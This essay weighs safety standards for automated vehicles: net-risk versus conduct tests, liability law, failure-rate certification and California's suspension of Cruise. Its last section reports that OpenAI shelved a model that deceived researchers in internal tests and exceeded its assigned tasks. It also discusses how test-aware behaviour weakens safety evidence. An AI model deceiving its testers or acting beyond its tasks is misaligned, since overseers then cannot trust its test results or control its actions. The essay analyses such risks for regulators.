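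However, *Automated vehicles* assumes that if individual cars behave like careful and competent drivers, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. A car could handle every situation an examiner thinks to test and still misread a harmless-looking scene that no person would misread. The behavioural test therefore depends heavily on the prediction that cars will continue to drive well outside it. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring ministers to monitor the fleet's actual performance and report on it every year.

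The department left explainability out of the principles because it thinks other regulations can deal with it better. Under the draft, an unexplained failure would therefore disqualify a vehicle only if it also showed that the vehicle drove badly. But under the sixth principle, vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, which would give the wheelchair users in the earlier example grounds to object. A draft United Nations regulation also uses the careful and competent standard. The department expected that regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

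### One fleet, two verdicts

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but causes every remaining death by rolling through a stop sign. Suppose these are the yearly figures for one city:

| Cause of pedestrian deaths | Human drivers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Running a stop sign | 10 | 4 |
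| Everything else | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 4 |

The fleet easily passes the German test because it kills 36 fewer people. It fails the British draft's first principle, which requires vehicles to obey traffic signs, but it may still be safer than careful and competent drivers. Even if such drivers never ran a stop sign and caused only half as many of the other deaths, they would kill 15 people a year. So the fleet could reach the Act's intended level of safety while driving in a way the draft prohibits.

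As in the invented city, waiting a year for a repair would lose 36 lives, far more than the repair could soon save at four a year. It would be better to license the fleet and give the company a deadline, unless the company would fix the fault only if refused a licence. The conduct test is still useful here because, unlike the total, it identifies the fault the company has to fix.

Judging conduct by legal fault can produce the opposite mistake. Koopman and Widen also describe a robotaxi fleet that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. The driver behind is legally to blame each time, so the fleet has no at-fault crashes on its record, even though its odd braking is causing crashes. They conclude that safety figures must include every crash, whoever is at fault. The fleet would probably also fail the British principle about predictable behaviour.

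### Koopman's objections to net risk

Koopman accepts a positive balance of risks as a minimum, but objects to treating it as enough. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that every car in America becomes autonomous and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have run red lights. He doubts that anyone would celebrate the 30,000 lives saved.

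The example is persuasive mainly because the children's risk has risen. Human drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians of all ages in 2022, so many more children would be dying than before, and they would have a stronger complaint than anyone else. In the stop-sign case, no one's risk has necessarily risen, so the objection is weaker. Much of what Koopman writes is also a prediction about what the public will tolerate. He may well be right, but people can reject something that would have been good for them.

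A total can also credit automation with safety gains that come from something else, which Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than ordinary ones, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. A person driving the same car might do better than the computer. They cite Goodall's analysis of one automation feature, whose early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment. This is a good reason to compare a system with people driving equally modern cars. Doing so makes little difference for Waymo, whose advantage in injury claims was almost as large against the newest cars.

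Koopman and Widen object that, legally, past good conduct doesn't excuse negligence. They write that someone who has saved a thousand lives gets no "coupon for one free homicide". They are right about guilt, but their objection doesn't settle whether to license the fleet. A court can hold a hospital liable for one careless operation without closing the hospital, and a company can likewise pay damages for a negligent crash and keep its fleet running.

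Koopman points out that American regulators normally order a recall when they can identify a specific defect, such as brakes that don't work well enough, and not just because a model crashes more often than others for no known reason. He imagines a city where every automated car drives like an average 18-year-old. The cars would misjudge many situations and might make the roads more dangerous, but regulators might not find a single fault to name. They could stop this fleet under a rule based on total crashes, but not under one that requires them to explain the failures first.

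He proposes setting a minimum for each aspect of safety and requiring a system to meet every one, however well it does on the others. These minimums include doing no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles, adding no substantial risk for any identifiable group, and never driving in a way for which a person could lose their licence. Once a system meets them all, he sees no reason to wait for it to be perfect.

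Requiring a minimum on each measure prevents a company from using its average to dismiss every other complaint. But a small shortfall on one measure could also rule out a fleet that would save thousands of people. Koopman wants the people affected to have a say in setting the minimums, and they would have to consider those lives. People would still weigh one kind of harm against another, but earlier and more openly.

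### Paying without an explanation

A victim who sues for negligence has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. Strict liability for products usually applies when the product is defective. In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason for strict product liability, which is that whoever profits from selling a product should also pay for the harm it does.

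Strict liability suits unexplained failures because a court doesn't have to find out whether any engineer made a mistake, or which one. Koopman and Widen suggest avoiding that search another way, by judging the computer's driving by the standard for human drivers and holding the manufacturer responsible for it. If the car ran a red light and hit someone, that would be negligent whatever had happened inside the software. This would be quicker and cheaper than a dispute about product design, but it works only when the car visibly drove badly.

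Under strict product liability, the victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In European law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Wei and colleagues say it is debatable whether diagnostic software that misses a tumour is defective in this sense or merely not very good. They cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. When a defect is hard to prove, patients have a reason to sue the doctor instead.

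That threat could change how doctors use an opaque system. In the model that Wei and colleagues describe, a doctor who wrongly overrules the system bears the whole cost of the mistake. If she follows the system and it is wrong, she bears only a share *s*, because the manufacturer may pay the rest. If the system is right with probability *p*, following it costs her less on average when:

(1 − p) × s < p

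p > s / (1 + s)

If the doctor would bear half the cost, following the system is safer for her whenever it is right more than a third of the time. The model leaves out her own evidence and her concern for the patient, and nobody would approve such an inaccurate system. But the model shows how liability could discourage her from checking the system, even though her check is supposed to be a safeguard.

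### When courts may presume a defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes product claims easier to win. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and covers software. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the European Parliament explains that they can ask a court for access to the manufacturer's evidence. If that isn't enough, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, on two conditions:

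- Proof would be excessively difficult for the claimant, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity.
- The claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are at least likely.

The first condition exists because manufacturers know more about their products than injured people do, a reason National Law Review quotes. According to DataGuidance, someone suing over an AI system has to argue that proof is too difficult, but doesn't have to prove that difficulty or explain how the system works for the court to accept it. The second condition, which the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* notes, prevents a claimant from winning on complexity alone. The manufacturer can also try to rebut the presumption.

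Suppose the invented city were in the EU, and the family of one of the five victims sued. They could ask for the car's logs. They would also have a strong argument that proof was too difficult for them, because the company's own engineers had failed to find the cause. They would then have to show that a defect was likely, perhaps with evidence that a careful driver would have seen the victim and stopped.

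Failure rates for a whole fleet of automated cars might help claimants. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 case in which the EU's highest court held that a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. A company with a safer fleet would reply that its failure rate is unusually low. The outcome would depend on whether the court compared the car with average drivers, with other automated cars or with what people could expect of it in that situation.

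The directive also lets a manufacturer escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. It would matter a great deal for failures that nobody could have foreseen, so a country that wanted all five families to receive compensation would have to remove it or set up a separate fund. Paying each family €1 million would cost €5 million a year, or €5 per resident of the city. This would be a cheap way to avoid leaving the families to bear the losses from a system that makes residents much safer.

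### Certifying a maximum failure rate

Regulators could instead set in advance how often a system may fail. In an April 2026 proposal, *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl object that the main laws and frameworks for AI require acceptable risk without giving a number for it. They would divide certification into two stages. First, a competent public authority would set a maximum failure probability, δ, and, with developers' help, define the range of conditions it covers. Then statistical tests would estimate an upper limit on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass only if that limit was no higher than δ.

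Levy and Perl illustrate the tests with an emergency braking system that must recognise pedestrians. Testers take images it classifies correctly and add many small random changes, such as glare or scratches on the lens. For each changed image, they record how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a suitable bell curve, the testers can estimate how often a change would cause a mistake. They average the results over many images and add a margin for sampling error. They don't need access to the system's internal workings and can repeat the test after every software update.

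The authority's choice of number matters more than the technique. For the braking example, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At the American death rate used earlier, 1.09 per 100 million miles, people driving at 30 mph cause about:

(1.09 / 100,000,000) × 30 ≈ 0.00000033 deaths per hour

If each failure killed one person, the aviation limit would be about 330 times stricter than that. An authority that chose it could keep out a fleet that would prevent most current road deaths. Levy and Perl let the authority decide how to choose a limit, but insist that it publish the number and be able to defend it to the people affected. That is an advantage over letting a developer choose a threshold in private.

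Their tests would struggle to show that a system met such a limit. The formula they use for sampling error, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of images required for 99% confidence:

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

Testing that many images at a million a second would take about 73,000 years. A more efficient formula would reduce the number to about 4.6 billion if none of them caused an error, which is feasible in a simulator. But the resulting probability is per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a one-in-a-billion chance of error in each could add up to about 1 in 10,000 per hour.

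The tests also start from images the system gets right, so they don't count a pedestrian it misses in an unaltered image. Levy and Perl say that the certificate doesn't cover explainability or situations outside the chosen range. The method could be useful for known hazards such as glare, but an unexplained failure may come from a condition nobody thought to include.

### California and Cruise

California's motor vehicle department had no numerical limit of this kind, but it restricted Cruise twice in 2023. Koopman (2024) reports that the department asked the company to halve its active fleet after a Cruise car and a fire truck collided, causing injury. On 24 October, three weeks after another Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, the department suspended the company's permits to run cars without a driver.

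The department's two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the department, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and had not told them that the car then moved again with the woman underneath. The department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that staff had not described the dragging in words.

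The suspension did not depend on comparing Cruise's total harm with that of human drivers. Cruise would probably have done badly in that comparison anyway, since its early crash rate was well above that of human ride-hail drivers. But withholding facts would have been a good reason to suspend even a company with a better record. Regulators rely on operators to report their own crashes, so when a company hides the facts of one crash, regulators have less reason to trust its other reports. The dragging was not an unexplained failure, and Cruise knew about it when it met the department.

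### When the worst case has no clear limit

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a general-purpose model it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and gone beyond the tasks they gave it. The Journal also reported that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help.

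One could try to judge such a model as one judges a robotaxi, by asking whether it does less harm than the people it replaces. Suppose a human assistant's mistakes cost an average of $1,000 a year, and the model's ordinary mistakes cost $200. The model also has a yearly chance *q* of causing a disaster that costs *D*. It is better than the assistant only if:

200 + q × D < 1,000

q < 800 / D

*q* must be below 1 in 1.25 million if the disaster would cost $1 billion, and below 1 in 1.25 billion if it would cost $1 trillion. Showing this from a record with no disasters would take about 3.75 million years of use in the first case and 3.75 billion in the second. A million copies running at once could complete the first in under four years, but the public would be exposed to the risk during that time.

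The average human assistant is a poor benchmark here because the comparison depends almost entirely on *D*, and nobody knows how large *D* could be. A robotaxi can kill only the people in or near it. A flaw shared by the whole fleet could kill many more, but regulators know the number of cars and can estimate the worst case. OpenAI had already concluded that the earlier GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* therefore required stronger safeguards for it. That rule depends on how much harm a model could do, regardless of whether it makes fewer mistakes than an office worker.

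A model's safety record is less reliable if the model deceives the researchers who test it, because its good results may reflect how it behaves in tests and be weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The prediction that it will keep doing less harm than people then has much weaker support, even if it has never hurt anyone. A driving system doesn't raise this problem, because it doesn't know it is being tested and doesn't act differently for an examiner.

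For such systems, OpenAI wants to move towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Other high-risk industries already use them. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes different precautions for each stage of a model's life. Researchers first work with the model in a contained environment. They test its alignment and monitor it closely when staff begin to use it, and add protection against misuse before release. Each move to the next stage has to pass a review.

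A safety case can show that engineers have reduced the damage a system could do at worst, even if they can't explain why it fails. For example, they might show that a model that deceives people has no route to the internet, or that a driverless car keeps to low speeds. But most of the value of a general-purpose model comes from letting it use other software and act without supervision, so restricting it also makes it less useful. The safety case also depends on the evidence that the model is contained, and an outsider would have to check that evidence because a developer such as OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

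In the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, too, OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and decided that the model had failed. It did not say in its announcement how close the result was. Still, the decision went against the company's immediate commercial interest, and OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The two-month wait did users fairly little harm, because they could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In the invented city, keeping the fleet off the road for the same two months would lead to about 13 more deaths.
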